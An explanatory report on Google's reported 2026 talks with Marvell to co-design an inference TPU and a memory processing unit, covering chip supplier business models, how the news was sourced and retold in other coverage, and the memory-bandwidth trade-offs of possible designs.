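# Google's talks with Marvell on custom inference chips: the April 2026 report and what followed

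## Why does Google need an outside company to build its AI chips?

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), but since the program began it has relied on other companies, mainly the American chip company Broadcom, to turn the designs into working hardware. According to Knobloch's *Marvell*, published by the German outlet heise, the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that Google was also negotiating with Marvell, a smaller American chip designer, over two more chips. Google and Marvell signed a commercial agreement that July.

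A TPU does two jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model. The chips run enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but it pays for inference on every request, because the chips have to do new calculations for each token (a word or piece of a word) that goes in or comes out.

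Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, tested an open model with 397 billion parameters on Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. They estimated a cost of about $0.181 per million tokens, or $181,000 per trillion, when each user received 100 tokens a second. The estimate fell to about $0.098 per million at a median response time of 20 seconds, because one chip can serve more users at once if they wait longer. Every answer still costs something, so a small saving per chip recurs each time somebody uses the product. The consultancy Deloitte projected that inference would account for two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

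The TPU is an accelerator, a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI models, and Nvidia's GPUs belong to the same broad class. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, so Google's designers fill much of the chip with blocks that do only that. In recent generations, each block is a 256-by-256 square of multiplying units. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), Google began the work in 2013, when it realized it would otherwise have to double its number of data centers to use AI at any scale. Search, Ads, YouTube and the Gemini models now all run on TPUs.

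The multiplying units also need a steady supply of numbers, which comes from two kinds of memory. SRAM sits inside the chip and is very fast, but it takes up so much silicon that the chip has room for only a little. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor. It is slower than SRAM but holds far more, with 192 gigabytes in each Ironwood. The model in the cost test has 397 billion parameters, which take up 397 gigabytes at one byte each, so it needs at least three Ironwoods. Those three have to exchange data constantly while they work on an answer, and the circuits that carry this traffic are a large part of the reason Google has partners.

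### From an idea to a data center

Google's engineers start with the chip's architecture, deciding how many matrix units and how much memory it should have, and how thousands of chips should connect. Google has kept this step for itself, and no outsider is better placed to do it, because Google also writes the models and software that the chip will run. Engineers then do the logic design, writing code that specifies what each circuit does on each tick of the chip's clock and simulating it to find mistakes. Google has mostly done this step too. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote in 2023 that Google had primarily designed its own AI chips, with Broadcom contributing varying amounts to the middle and back end of the process.

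In the back end, or physical design, engineers place billions of transistors on a die (the piece of silicon), route the wires between them, and make sure that every signal arrives on time without the chip overheating. The rules change with each manufacturing process. For Ironwood, Broadcom turned Google's specifications into a design that a factory could make, according to Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka*. American companies keep the logic design and outsource the physical design and packaging because American engineers are expensive, according to a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times relayed by TrendForce, a market research firm. That can't fully explain Google's choice, because its main partner, Broadcom, is also American and has about 49% of its employees in North America, according to its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025.

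The input and output circuits are a better explanation. Data enters and leaves the chip through circuits called SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which combine many slower parallel signals into one very fast stream and split it up again at the other end. At such speeds even a short wire badly distorts the signal, so designing a SerDes is largely analog work. Engineers can't simply generate the circuit from code, and they have to prove that each design works in real silicon. Broadcom can develop a SerDes once and use it for several customers and in its own products, while Google would have to recover the whole cost from TPUs. Broadcom and Marvell both offer SerDes in their collections of ready-made building blocks for custom chips, and these collections are probably the hardest thing for a customer to replace.

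Someone also has to plan the package, which joins the compute die to its HBM, before the design is final. The usual method is CoWoS, a process from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). It places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them. A partner brings access to CoWoS capacity as well as skill. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of that capacity at roughly 60% and Broadcom's at about 15%, or some 150,000 wafers, and judged that packaging now limits the supply of AI chips more than making the silicon does.

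The next step is tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory for its first production. TSMC, not the design partner, makes the TPUs. Marvell owns no chip factories, and Broadcom keeps its own for specialties such as radio filters and lasers while sending most of its wafer production to TSMC and other foundries. The partner manages the factory's work and deals with any faults in the first chips, which can mean revising the design and making the chip again. Marvell's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) claims that since 2018 the share of its programs in which the first version of the chip went straight to production has improved by 90%, and that the average tape-out cycle has shortened by about 60%. Marvell doesn't give the starting share, so it is hard to know how often a first attempt succeeds today.

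The partner also manages the subcontractors that test and assemble the chips in volume. Its last job is to secure supply. Chips take months to make, so the partner has to order wafers, packaging and memory well ahead of need. According to Marvell's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2026, Marvell typically places firm orders up to 26 weeks before delivery and may commit up to 52 weeks ahead to secure capacity, occasionally before it has a binding order from the customer. If the customer then wants fewer chips, Marvell can be left with the excess stock.

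### Buying chips or buying design work

Whoever buys the wafers and memory carries that risk and can charge for it. In a turnkey arrangement, which is how Broadcom has worked with Google, the partner buys everything and sells finished, tested chips at a price per unit. Google deals with one company and needs fewer engineers and buyers of its own, but it pays what Patel and colleagues call "a hefty margin" on every chip. It also gives up some control, because the partner has done the physical layout and owns the SerDes inside it, so Google can't take the same design to a competitor without redoing much of the work.

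A partner paid mainly for design services charges a fee for the engineering (called non-recurring engineering, or NRE), and the customer buys the manufacturing and memory directly. The customer pays less per chip and has more say over where its chips come from, but it also has to forecast demand and bear the cost of unsold stock and defective wafers.

Google's arrangement with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, falls between the two. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026), Google designs the compute die, MediaTek provides a second die for input and output, and Google buys the HBM. Counterpoint thinks Google's main motive is to avoid a markup on memory, and estimates that the supplier adds 15% to 20% to the price of the HBM under the turnkey arrangement. That is an outside estimate of private terms, but the reasoning is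 sound, because Google can buy memory itself and the total markup would grow with every TPU it installs.

*Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* (Bajarin, 2026) sorts the companies that help design custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), into five business models. Their margins run from the teens, for companies that do mostly back-end work, to the mid-50s, for those that take on the whole program. If these are gross margins, something that costs the supplier $100 to deliver sells for about $118 at a 15% margin and about $222 at 55%. Switching to the cheaper supplier would save Google less than that difference, because the supplier does less and Google would have to pay its own people to do the rest. Patel and colleagues estimate that, even with Broadcom's margin included, an Ironwood TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200 server.

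Bajarin's general rule is that cloud companies outsource whatever is scarce, risky or urgent, and take work back where doing it themselves lowers cost or improves control. Google fits this rather well. It never gave up the architecture, and it is now taking back the compute die and the memory purchasing, while outside companies still handle most of the SerDes, back-end design and packaging. According to Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, a trade report from June 2026, Google is making the main compute die of one later TPU while MediaTek does the input and output and the back-end design. Google therefore still needs outside companies, but for fewer things than before, and it has less reason to buy them all from the same one.

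### The three suppliers

Broadcom sells networking chips, custom accelerators and business software, including VMware. It had about 33,000 employees in late 2025, 57% of them in research and development. Its AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the quarter that ended in February 2026, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Besides Google, its customers for custom accelerators include OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom also makes the switches that connect accelerators in a data center, so a customer can get the processor and much of the network from one company.

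MediaTek is best known for smartphone processors, and custom AI chips are a new business for it. In 2026 it doubled its forecast for that year's revenue from these chips to $2 billion. TVBS News, a Taiwanese outlet, reports that all of it should come in the fourth quarter from MediaTek's first big project, which the industry widely believes is a TPU. By August the company was aiming for as much as 20% of its addressable market in custom accelerators by 2027, up from an earlier target of 10% to 15%, according to Ansari (2026). Price is part of MediaTek's appeal, and Peddie estimates that its costs are about 20% to 30% below those of alternative partners. Published accounts disagree about which eighth-generation TPU MediaTek works on, and Google has not fully disclosed how the work is divided. Counterpoint Research names the training chip, TPU 8t, while Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026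 that MediaTek was handling the inference chip, TPU 8i, and Broadcom the 8t.

Marvell makes chips that move and store data: optical links within and between data centers, Ethernet switches, and storage controllers. Its revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, was $8.2 billion, 74% of it from data centers. Optical links brought in roughly half of that data center revenue, and custom chips about a quarter, or some $1.5 billion. Revenue has grown quickly since, reaching a record $3.16 billion in the quarter reported on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). Marvell already does custom work for other cloud companies, including on Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia AI accelerators. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware estimated that Broadcom and Marvell together held roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips. Counterpoint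 Research expects MediaTek to be second to Broadcom by 2028, measured by shipments.

Marvell also sells custom chips that support an AI accelerator. It calls the accelerator an XPU and the supporting chips "XPU attach". These are network interfaces, power controllers, security processors, and memory expanders, which give a processor access to more memory than fits beside it. At a 2025 investor event, Marvell forecast a 2028 market of $40 billion for custom XPUs and $15 billion for attach chips, with the attach market growing about twice as fast, Converge Digest reported. The forecasts come from a company that sells both kinds of chip. Of the 18 custom designs Marvell had won by the time of the event, 13 were attach chips and five were XPUs.

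In Bajarin's analysis, a supplier in Marvell's position may earn only thin margins on an accelerator alone, so its profit depends on winning the attach chip business too. According to the April report, Google was discussing one of each with Marvell: a new TPU and a memory processing unit to work alongside Google's TPUs.

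## What did the April 2026 report say, and how firm was it?

On 19 April 2026, Qianer Liu of The Information reported that Google was in talks with Marvell to develop two chips, a memory processing unit and a new TPU built specifically for inference, to run AI models more efficiently. Liu cited "two people with direct knowledge of the discussions" and linked the talks to growing demand for inference, noting that Nvidia had released an inference chip in March using technology licensed from the startup Groq.

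All of that is in the free opening of the article. The Information limits the rest to subscribers, so most people learned the further details, including the production plans, from other journalists' retellings. These largely agree, but they all rely on the same article, so they can't confirm it and would repeat any wrong number from Liu's sources.

Two people with direct knowledge are fairly good sources for the claim that talks were going on, but much weaker support for any guess about how the talks would end, which they couldn't have known. They were also anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they worked for Google, Marvell or someone else, or whether they stood to gain from the publicity.

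### The details behind the paywall

Reuters ran its own account the same day. Christy (2026), in *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips*, wrote that the companies aimed to finish designing the memory processing unit "as soon as next year" and then hand it off for test production. The design would therefore be finished in 2027 at the earliest, and that date was only a target. Turning a finished design into a working product also takes time. FUNDA (2026), in the investment newsletter *Deep|AI Infra 2026*, wrote that a failed tape-out in the second half of 2025 had delayed one of MediaTek's TPUs by several months, and expected large shipments to begin only in the fourth quarter of 2026. On a similar schedule, a memory chip whose design Marvell finished in 2027 would probably not reach Google's data centers in quantity before 2028.

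The planned volume comes from other retellings. The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* reports that Google intended to make nearly two million memory processing units. Wallstreetcn's *Google Seeks Partnership with Marvell to Develop AI Inference Chips* (2026), the fullest account, adds that the talks were at an early stage and the figure could still change.

The figure of two million memory chips is hard to interpret because neither account gives a period for it. It could be one year's production or the total over the chip's life. Wallstreetcn compared it with Morgan Stanley's estimate of about 6 million TPUs in 2027, which would mean one memory chip for every three TPUs. But the memory chip would probably arrive after 2027, when Google expects to be making many more TPUs. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* cites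 a projection of more than 35 million TPUs by 2028, without naming the forecaster. That would mean about one memory chip for every 17 or 18 TPUs. The figure therefore suggests that Google had a serious product in mind, but it doesn't show how many TPUs would be paired with a memory chip.

Both The Decoder and Wallstreetcn reported that the two kinds of chip would divide tasks according to how much computing and memory each needed. Much less was reported about the new TPU, and Wallstreetcn wrote that its design schedule and planned volume were both unclear. This gap matters because a new TPU would compete far more directly with Broadcom's work than a memory chip would.

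Wallstreetcn also cited a Google employee who said the company already had plans for inference chips and sped them up after Nvidia's March launch. Marvell was a plausible choice, since it had helped design Groq's first inference chip. Wallstreetcn wrote that Google had previously bought only off-the-shelf chips from Marvell, such as controllers that let servers share memory, and that the new chips would be the first made to order. That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026), which credits Marvell with existing work on Axion, Google's own server processor.

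### What was still open

The Next Web noted on the day of the report that the companies had not signed a contract. None of the accounts described so far gave a price for the chips or for Marvell's design work.

It was also unclear who would manufacture the chips. Wallstreetcn wrote that TSMC made Google's existing chips but that nobody had confirmed it for the new ones. The Next Web's follow-up was less careful, stating that TSMC makes every chip Google designs. That may have been true of past chips, but it was a poor basis for predicting what Marvell would do. In June, *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026) reported that Google had given Marvell a networking chip for a TPU that would use Intel's 18A or 18AP manufacturing process. The networking chip isn't one of the two in Liu's report, but it suggests that Google was willing to consider manufacturers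 other than TSMC.

The chip's architecture was also unclear, since the name "memory processing unit" describes a purpose and could fit several quite different designs. In *Google Reportedly Pulls Marvell Into a Two-Chip TPU Plan*, Mujtaba suggested that the chip might process data inside the memory itself, and also compared it with Nvidia's Groq-based product. These were guesses, and Mujtaba called the stage of the talks "a mystery".

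Google and Marvell did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on 19 April, and Christy wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The companies had still not responded when Reuters published a second story the next day, *Marvell shares gain on report of deal talks with Google* (Singh, 2026). Silence is normal during a negotiation, so it is weak evidence either way. In August, Marvell confirmed that the two companies were working together on custom chips by disclosing the signed agreements in a filing.

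### Did anyone else have the story?

FUNDA had reported at least part of this five days earlier. Its newsletter of 14 April said Google was "actively negotiating" TPU projects with Marvell, which would provide design services much as MediaTek does. It said the projects were at "early-stage specification definition", meaning the two sides were still working out what the chips should do. The discussions, it said, also covered a dedicated inference accelerator, Google's answer to the Groq-based chip.

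This is the best support for Liu's report from the same month, because FUNDA published first and can't have copied it. But FUNDA wrote of TPU projects and an inference accelerator, while Liu wrote of an inference TPU and a memory processing unit. They may have been using different names for the same chips, or hearing about different parts of a wider discussion. It's also unclear whether they had different sources. FUNDA sells research to investors, and the same people may well have talked to both.

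On Monday, 20 April, the investment bank JPMorgan rejected the conclusion some investors had drawn from the story, that Marvell had "won" Google's TPU business. According to Yahoo Finance's *Marvell falls back after reports on Google AI chip talks*, JPMorgan called this false and argued that Google was still talking to several chip companies, while Broadcom remained the clear incumbent. This doesn't contradict Liu's report, which never said Marvell had won the business, and Google could be talking to Marvell as well as other suppliers.

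JPMorgan may even have supported part of the report. According to a short summary of an Investing.com article, *JPMorgan says Marvell stock TPU business reports are false*, the bank described "more substantive talks" between the companies about a Groq-style chip and about networking. This is thin evidence because it is a summary of an article about the bank's note, and the original wording may have been more careful. If the summary is accurate, though, JPMorgan was more doubtful about the new TPU than about Google's relationship with Marvell.

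### What changed in the retelling

Some of the changes were small. Christy's "as soon as next year" became "by next year" in The Decoder and in The Next Web's follow-up, which made the earliest possible date read like a deadline. Wallstreetcn's summary applied the figure of two million to the two chips together, but the article's body applied it only to the memory processing unit.

Other coverage presented the talks as a deal. The headline of Business Today's *Google to partner with Marvell to develop new AI chips* treats the partnership as settled, but the article describes the companies as "reportedly in discussions". Quartz (2026) stated as fact that Google was developing inference chips "in partnership with Marvell Technology", and credited Bloomberg. The Bloomberg feature of 20 April, *Google Bets on New Chips to Boost AI Results, Challenging Nvidia* (2026), opens with the likely introduction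 of new inference chips, which is a different claim from a partnership with Marvell. Google introduced one such chip, the TPU 8i, two days later. Quartz also quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on why it now made sense to specialize chips, but he was talking about specialization in general, and his remark doesn't confirm anything about Marvell.

The claim that negotiations were at a "late stage" comes from the least reliable source, *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* (2026), a stock-promotion text posted under a California government web address. Nothing in the text deserves any weight. It credits the news to a Reuters exclusive of 22 April, but Reuters had relayed The Information's story on 19 April, and both FUNDA and Wallstreetcn described the talks as early. It also presents the memory chip as a way to cut the cost of training, although Liu's report was about inference.

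The Next Web's article of 19 April is much better, and it rightly stresses that there was no contract. But it wrongly says Ironwood "debuted this month". Google had announced the chip a year earlier, in April 2025. TrendForce was already discussing it in October 2025, and 郑 (2026), in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also dates its launch to 2025. The mistake makes Google's inference program look newer than it was.

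The Next Web also wrote that MediaTek had worked on Ironwood, at least on the input and output parts. That is doubtful, because TrendForce named Broadcom as Google's partner on the chip, and FUNDA described a later TPU as MediaTek's first venture into custom AI chips.

Its list of Google's partners also changed. The first article listed Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and TSMC, and the follow-up replaced TSMC with Intel. Both lists included Marvell, even though the follow-up said further down that Marvell would become a design partner only if the talks produced a contract.

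### Who said Google was moving away from Broadcom?

The free opening of Liu's article doesn't mention Broadcom. In the second Reuters story, Singh wrote that the report "signals that Google might be looking to diversify from Broadcom". This was Reuters' own tentative inference. Knobloch's article for heise then attributed that aim to The Information, and gave the same reason as Singh, the surging demand for Google's chips. The wording is so close that Knobloch may have credited Reuters' inference to the wrong outlet.

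Even so, The Information probably did write about Broadcom further down in its article. The Decoder, which lists The Information as its only source, reported that Google wanted to depend less on Broadcom because Broadcom charges a high fee for every TPU produced. Wallstreetcn gave the same motive. The detail about fees isn't in either Reuters story, so the two outlets most likely took it from Liu's full article. Before any of these reports, FUNDA had also written that Google meant to "diversify its vendor base".

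According to The Next Web, a 2023 article in The Information described Granite Redux, a chip Google had started on the year before. Marvell would take Broadcom's place on the project, and Google expected to save billions of dollars a year. Google's spokesperson at the time called Broadcom "an excellent partner". Readers who remembered that report would naturally see the new talks as a second attempt.

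The claim that Google was leaving Broadcom, rather than adding another supplier, came mostly from headlines. Wallstreetcn ran a headline about an "accelerating shift away from Broadcom", but its article concluded that Google was adding options rather than switching completely. The Next Web called it "diversification, not substitution". In *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips*, a discussion on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, the site's founder, Nenni, wondered whether Google wanted a more resilient supply chain or was using Marvell as "pricing leverage" against Broadcom. If Google wanted leverage, the talks would be useful to it even if they came to nothing. There is no direct evidence for this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat talks with a rival supplier as a decision to switch.

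The order of events also counts against the idea of a break. Google had renewed its commitment to Broadcom less than two weeks before Liu's report:

- **6 April:** Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, and a separate one to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". Pattanaik (2026), in *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic*, attached the date to the second agreement, which is the more natural reading. Many later articles applied it to the TPUs as well.
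- **9 April:** Intel and Google announced a multi-year deal for server processors and custom infrastructure chips, according to The Next Web.
- **14 April:** FUNDA wrote that Google was negotiating TPU projects with Marvell.
- **19 April:** The Information published Liu's report, and Reuters relayed it.
- **20 April:** Reuters raised the possibility that Google was diversifying from Broadcom. JPMorgan disputed the claim that Marvell had won the TPU business.
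- **22 April:** Google unveiled the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference at its Cloud Next conference, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026).

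## What would a memory processing unit do beside a TPU?

Google has not published the design of the memory processing unit. At least three different kinds of chip could share work with a TPU as the April accounts described: a processor placed beside memory, a controller that attaches extra memory, and a chip that holds its data in SRAM. Which is worth building depends on what slows a TPU down when it runs a model.

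### How a model writes an answer

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, multiplying it by large grids of weights (the model's parameters). For attention, the chip calculates a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to score how much each one matters, then blends their values in proportion to those scores.

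Inference starts with prefill, in which the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can send thousands of them through a layer together. As it goes, it stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache. By the end of prefill, the chip has cached the keys and values for the whole prompt and generated the first token of the answer.

The rest of the answer comes from decode, one token at a time, because the model can't work out the next token until it has the last one. For each new token, the chip goes through the same steps in every layer:

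1. It calculates the token's query, key and value, and adds the key and value to the cache.
2. It reads all the stored keys, compares them with the query, and then reads and blends the stored values.
3. It reads the feed-forward weights, multiplies the result by them, and passes it to the next layer.

After the last layer, the chip picks a token and returns to the first layer to produce the next one. The cache saves the chip from recalculating the keys and values of the whole conversation each time, but the chip has to read the entire cache, along with the model's weights, for every token it produces.

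### Why memory speed sets the pace

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline rule uses it to give the fastest speed the chip can reach:

speed = min(peak compute, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. When intensity is low, the arithmetic units finish with each byte before the next one arrives, so adding more units doesn't speed up the work.

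Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list a memory bandwidth of 8,601 GB a second for Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, and a peak of 10.1 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. They write that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the matrix units on the sister chip, the TPU 8t, so about 5 quadrillion is a reasonable guess for 8-bit numbers on the 8i. Dividing that by the bandwidth shows that the chip would have to do about 590 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

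When a TPU decodes for a single user, it does two operations with each one-byte weight it reads, a multiplication and an addition, and doesn't use that weight again until the next token. By the roofline rule, it runs at about 17 trillion operations a second, a third of 1% of its peak. Prefill doesn't have this problem, because the chip can use each weight for thousands of prompt tokens after reading it once.

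Ma and Patterson (2026), who both work at Google, describe the same contrast in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They expect the mismatch to get worse, because the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

The usual remedy is batching. A chip that serves 300 users at once can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises the intensity to about 600. Batching doesn't do this for the KV cache, because every conversation has its own.

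Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, 80 layers, and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. (A head is one of several attention mechanisms working in parallel, and its dimension is how many numbers each of its keys and values contains.) Each token adds a key and a value for every head in every layer. At one byte per number, that comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes of cache per token. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up about 21.5 GB. The TPU 8i has 288 GB of HBM, and the weights fill 70 GB of it, so there is room for about ten such conversations, far fewer than 300.

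For each step of decode, the chip has to read the weights once and every active conversation's cache once. Dividing those bytes by the bandwidth gives the shortest possible time:

| Conversations on one TPU 8i | Data read per step | Shortest time per token | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a very short prompt | 70 GB | 8.1 ms | 123 |
| One of 131,072 tokens | 91.5 GB | 10.6 ms | 94 |
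| Ten of 131,072 tokens | 285 GB | 33.1 ms | 30 |

Real systems are slower because they never quite reach full bandwidth and lose time passing data between chips. With ten long conversations, the KV cache makes up three quarters of what the chip reads.

Serving more users doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of attention either. If the model has 64 query heads, eight of them share each stored key and value, and the chip does about 16 operations per byte of cache however many conversations it handles. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a technical blog post, describes the same problem on GPUs, where serving more users barely improves utilization for attention during decode.

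Google could instead spread the model over more TPUs. Eight TPUs would cut the reading time by a factor of eight, not counting communication between them, but Google would be paying for eight sets of arithmetic units that sit idle through most of decode. A memory processing unit is worth having if it supplies memory capacity or bandwidth more cheaply than another TPU would.

The saving might have to come from the memory itself. In September 2026 Nikhil Cherian of Google Cloud said that high-performance memory made up more than 75% of the cost of AI server hardware, according to *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs* (Hart, 2026). This is a single remark reported by a minor outlet, but if it's roughly right, leaving out the arithmetic units would save little, and the new chip would need memory cheaper than HBM. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35%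 from 2023 to 2025, while the price of DDR4, an ordinary server memory, fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they expect the gap between the two to keep widening in the long run.

### Computing beside the memory

One possible design puts a processor next to a large store of memory and has it compute attention. The KV cache sits in that memory, so the TPU no longer has to read it. In each layer, the TPU sends the new token's query, key and value to the processor and gets back the attention result. For the example model, the data sent both ways is about 18,000 numbers per layer, or roughly 3 MB per token across all 80 layers at two bytes each. The memory-side processor reads 21.5 GB to produce those results, about 7,000 times the data that crosses the link.

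Engineers call this near-memory compute. Ma and Patterson distinguish it from processing-in-memory, which builds small processors into the memory die. They estimate that processing-in-memory gives five to ten times the standard bandwidth per watt, compared with two to five times for near-memory compute. They still prefer near-memory compute for data centers, mainly because of the software. A processor inside a memory die works on a bank of only 32 to 64 MB, so programmers would have to cut the example's cache into several hundred pieces that rarely interact. A near-memory chip can work on 16 to 32 GB at a time, enough for the whole cache.

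One product they cite is Marvell's Structera A. It has 16 Arm processor cores, four channels of DDR5 memory and 200 GB a second of memory bandwidth, according to Marvell's *CXL Near-Memory Compute and Expansion*. The product brief, *Structera A 2504 Memory-Expansion Controller*, gives a maximum capacity of 4 TB, enough to hold about 186 of the example's conversations.

The chip has enough capacity, but its bandwidth is too low. At 200 GB a second, it needs 107 milliseconds to read one of those conversations, so the user would get at most nine tokens a second. A TPU 8i reads the same data from its HBM in 2.5 milliseconds. Marvell (2024) aimed the chip at recommendation models, which look up scattered entries in enormous tables, so this is hardly a fault in the product, but a version for attention would have to be very different. TechInsights' *Marvell’s Structera A Brings Near-memory Processing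 to CXL* (2025) reported that the chip was still at the sampling stage in May 2025.

Cheap memory provides little bandwidth per watt. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a DDR5 module delivers about 4 GB a second per watt and a stack of HBM4 about 41. Matching the bandwidth of one TPU 8i would take some 170 DDR5 modules, which alone would draw about two kilowatts. A near-memory chip for fast attention would therefore probably need HBM or something similar, which would undo much of the saving. One possible solution is to put the processor in the base die, the bottom layer of an HBM stack. Ma and Patterson expect this to keep HBM's full bandwidth while cutting power by a factor of two to three, because the data travels a shorter distance. Marvell already offers custom HBM, so it has some relevant experience.

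Even then, the gain has to come from added bandwidth. Without the caches of ten long conversations, the TPU reads only its 70 GB of weights, which takes 8.1 milliseconds. If the memory side also takes 8.1 milliseconds, each user waits about 16 milliseconds per token, half as long as before. The two chips can also alternate between two groups of ten users so that neither sits idle, which quadruples total output. But to read 215 GB in 8.1 milliseconds, the memory side needs 26 TB a second, three times the TPU's own bandwidth. Together the two chips would have four times the bandwidth of the TPU alone, so output would rise only in proportion to bandwidth.

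The reported volume looks low for this design. Even the most generous outside estimate implied only one memory chip for every three TPUs, and one chip could hardly handle attention for three TPUs loaded like this. But Google may plan to pair the chip with only some of its TPUs.

Ma and Patterson's article is still the best public hint that people at Google were considering this kind of design. They published it in January 2026, three months before the report of the talks. They mention a Marvell product and thank Jeff Dean and other senior Google engineers for their comments. But near-memory compute is only one of four research directions they recommend, and a research agenda is weak evidence of what a company has decided to build.

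### Adding memory over a link

A much simpler chip would be a controller that attaches extra memory, probably over CXL (Compute Express Link), a standard for connecting memory and accelerators to processors. It would not compute attention. The caches of idle conversations would move from the TPU to this memory. When a user replied, the TPU would fetch the cache back instead of running prefill again.

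In this design, the whole cache crosses the link. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection, the kind Structera A has, carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, so the example's cache takes a third of a second to arrive. That delay is tolerable before an answer, and much shorter than the roughly eight seconds one TPU 8i would need to repeat prefill for the same conversation, even at its peak speed. But if the cache had to be fetched again for every token, the link would limit the user to three tokens a second, so the design adds capacity without making decode faster.

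Capacity may be Google's greatest need for AI agents, which work through a task in many turns and pause while they run a search or a program. Nvidia describes agent sessions that exceed a hundred turns and build up hundreds of thousands of tokens. Keeping all the caches from such sessions in HBM during the pauses would be wasteful.

Marvell sells a controller for this purpose, Structera X. Marvell (2026) describes using it to expand one server's memory and to let several servers share a pool, so that one can use memory another doesn't need. The company also makes custom CXL chips for cloud operators. The smallest step for both companies would be a custom version of the off-the-shelf controllers that Google had reportedly bought from Marvell. The word "processing" in the reported name is slight evidence against this, since a controller mainly moves data, but journalists and their sources may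 have used the name loosely.

A faster link, such as Marvell's Photonic Fabric, would let such a chip do more. Photonic Fabric carries data as light and came from Celestial AI, a startup that Marvell agreed in late 2025 to buy for about $3.25 billion upfront. According to Converge Digest's *Marvell Industry Analyst Day*, a single Photonic Fabric chiplet (a small die that shares a package with the main chip) can carry 16 terabits a second each way. It could deliver the example's cache in about 11 milliseconds, if the memory at the far end could supply data that fast. That is about 30 times faster than the PCIe link and about four times slower than the TPU's own HBM.

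Marvell advertises up to 32 TB of shared memory for KV caches, located up to 50 meters from the accelerators, and "up to 2-3x higher token throughput". At 32 TB, the memory would hold nearly 1,500 conversations of the size used in the example. The throughput figure deserves less weight because Marvell describes no test behind it in the announcement and seems to be comparing the system with one that fetches caches from storage drives.

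### A decode chip full of SRAM

Nvidia's March inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), keeps its working data in SRAM to avoid slow memory. Nvidia says each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB a second. That is 17 times the bandwidth of a TPU 8i's HBM, but the SRAM has less than a five-hundredth of the HBM's capacity.

Nvidia therefore links 256 LPUs into a rack called the LPX, which has 128 GB of SRAM in total. The example model's weights would fill 140 of the chips, and the rack would have room for two of the long conversations, compared with ten on a single TPU 8i.

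An LPX rack can work beside ordinary GPUs in three ways, and each sends different data over the link:

- **Splitting prefill from decode:** The GPUs run prefill and hand over the whole KV cache once per turn. The LPUs do all of decode.
- **Splitting attention from feed-forward:** The GPUs keep the KV cache and do the attention. The LPUs hold the feed-forward weights, and the two exchange intermediate results for every token.
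- **Drafting:** The LPUs run a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, and a large model on the GPUs checks the guesses together. Only the draft tokens and corrections cross the link.

When Nvidia splits attention from feed-forward, the accelerator keeps the cache and the LPUs take the weights. A near-memory processor would instead take the cache. Nvidia's arrangement suits an SRAM design because the weights have a fixed size and every user shares them, while the caches grow with each conversation. The reported division of tasks by computing and memory needs could therefore describe either arrangement.

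Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured an LPX system at 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, with 100,000 tokens of context. A single TPU 8i could reach at most about 280 tokens a second on that model at one byte per weight, even with no cache to read. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia's result came from a private system before release, while its rivals' results came from services with live customers, so the published fourfold lead over the nearest competitor may overstate LPX's advantage.

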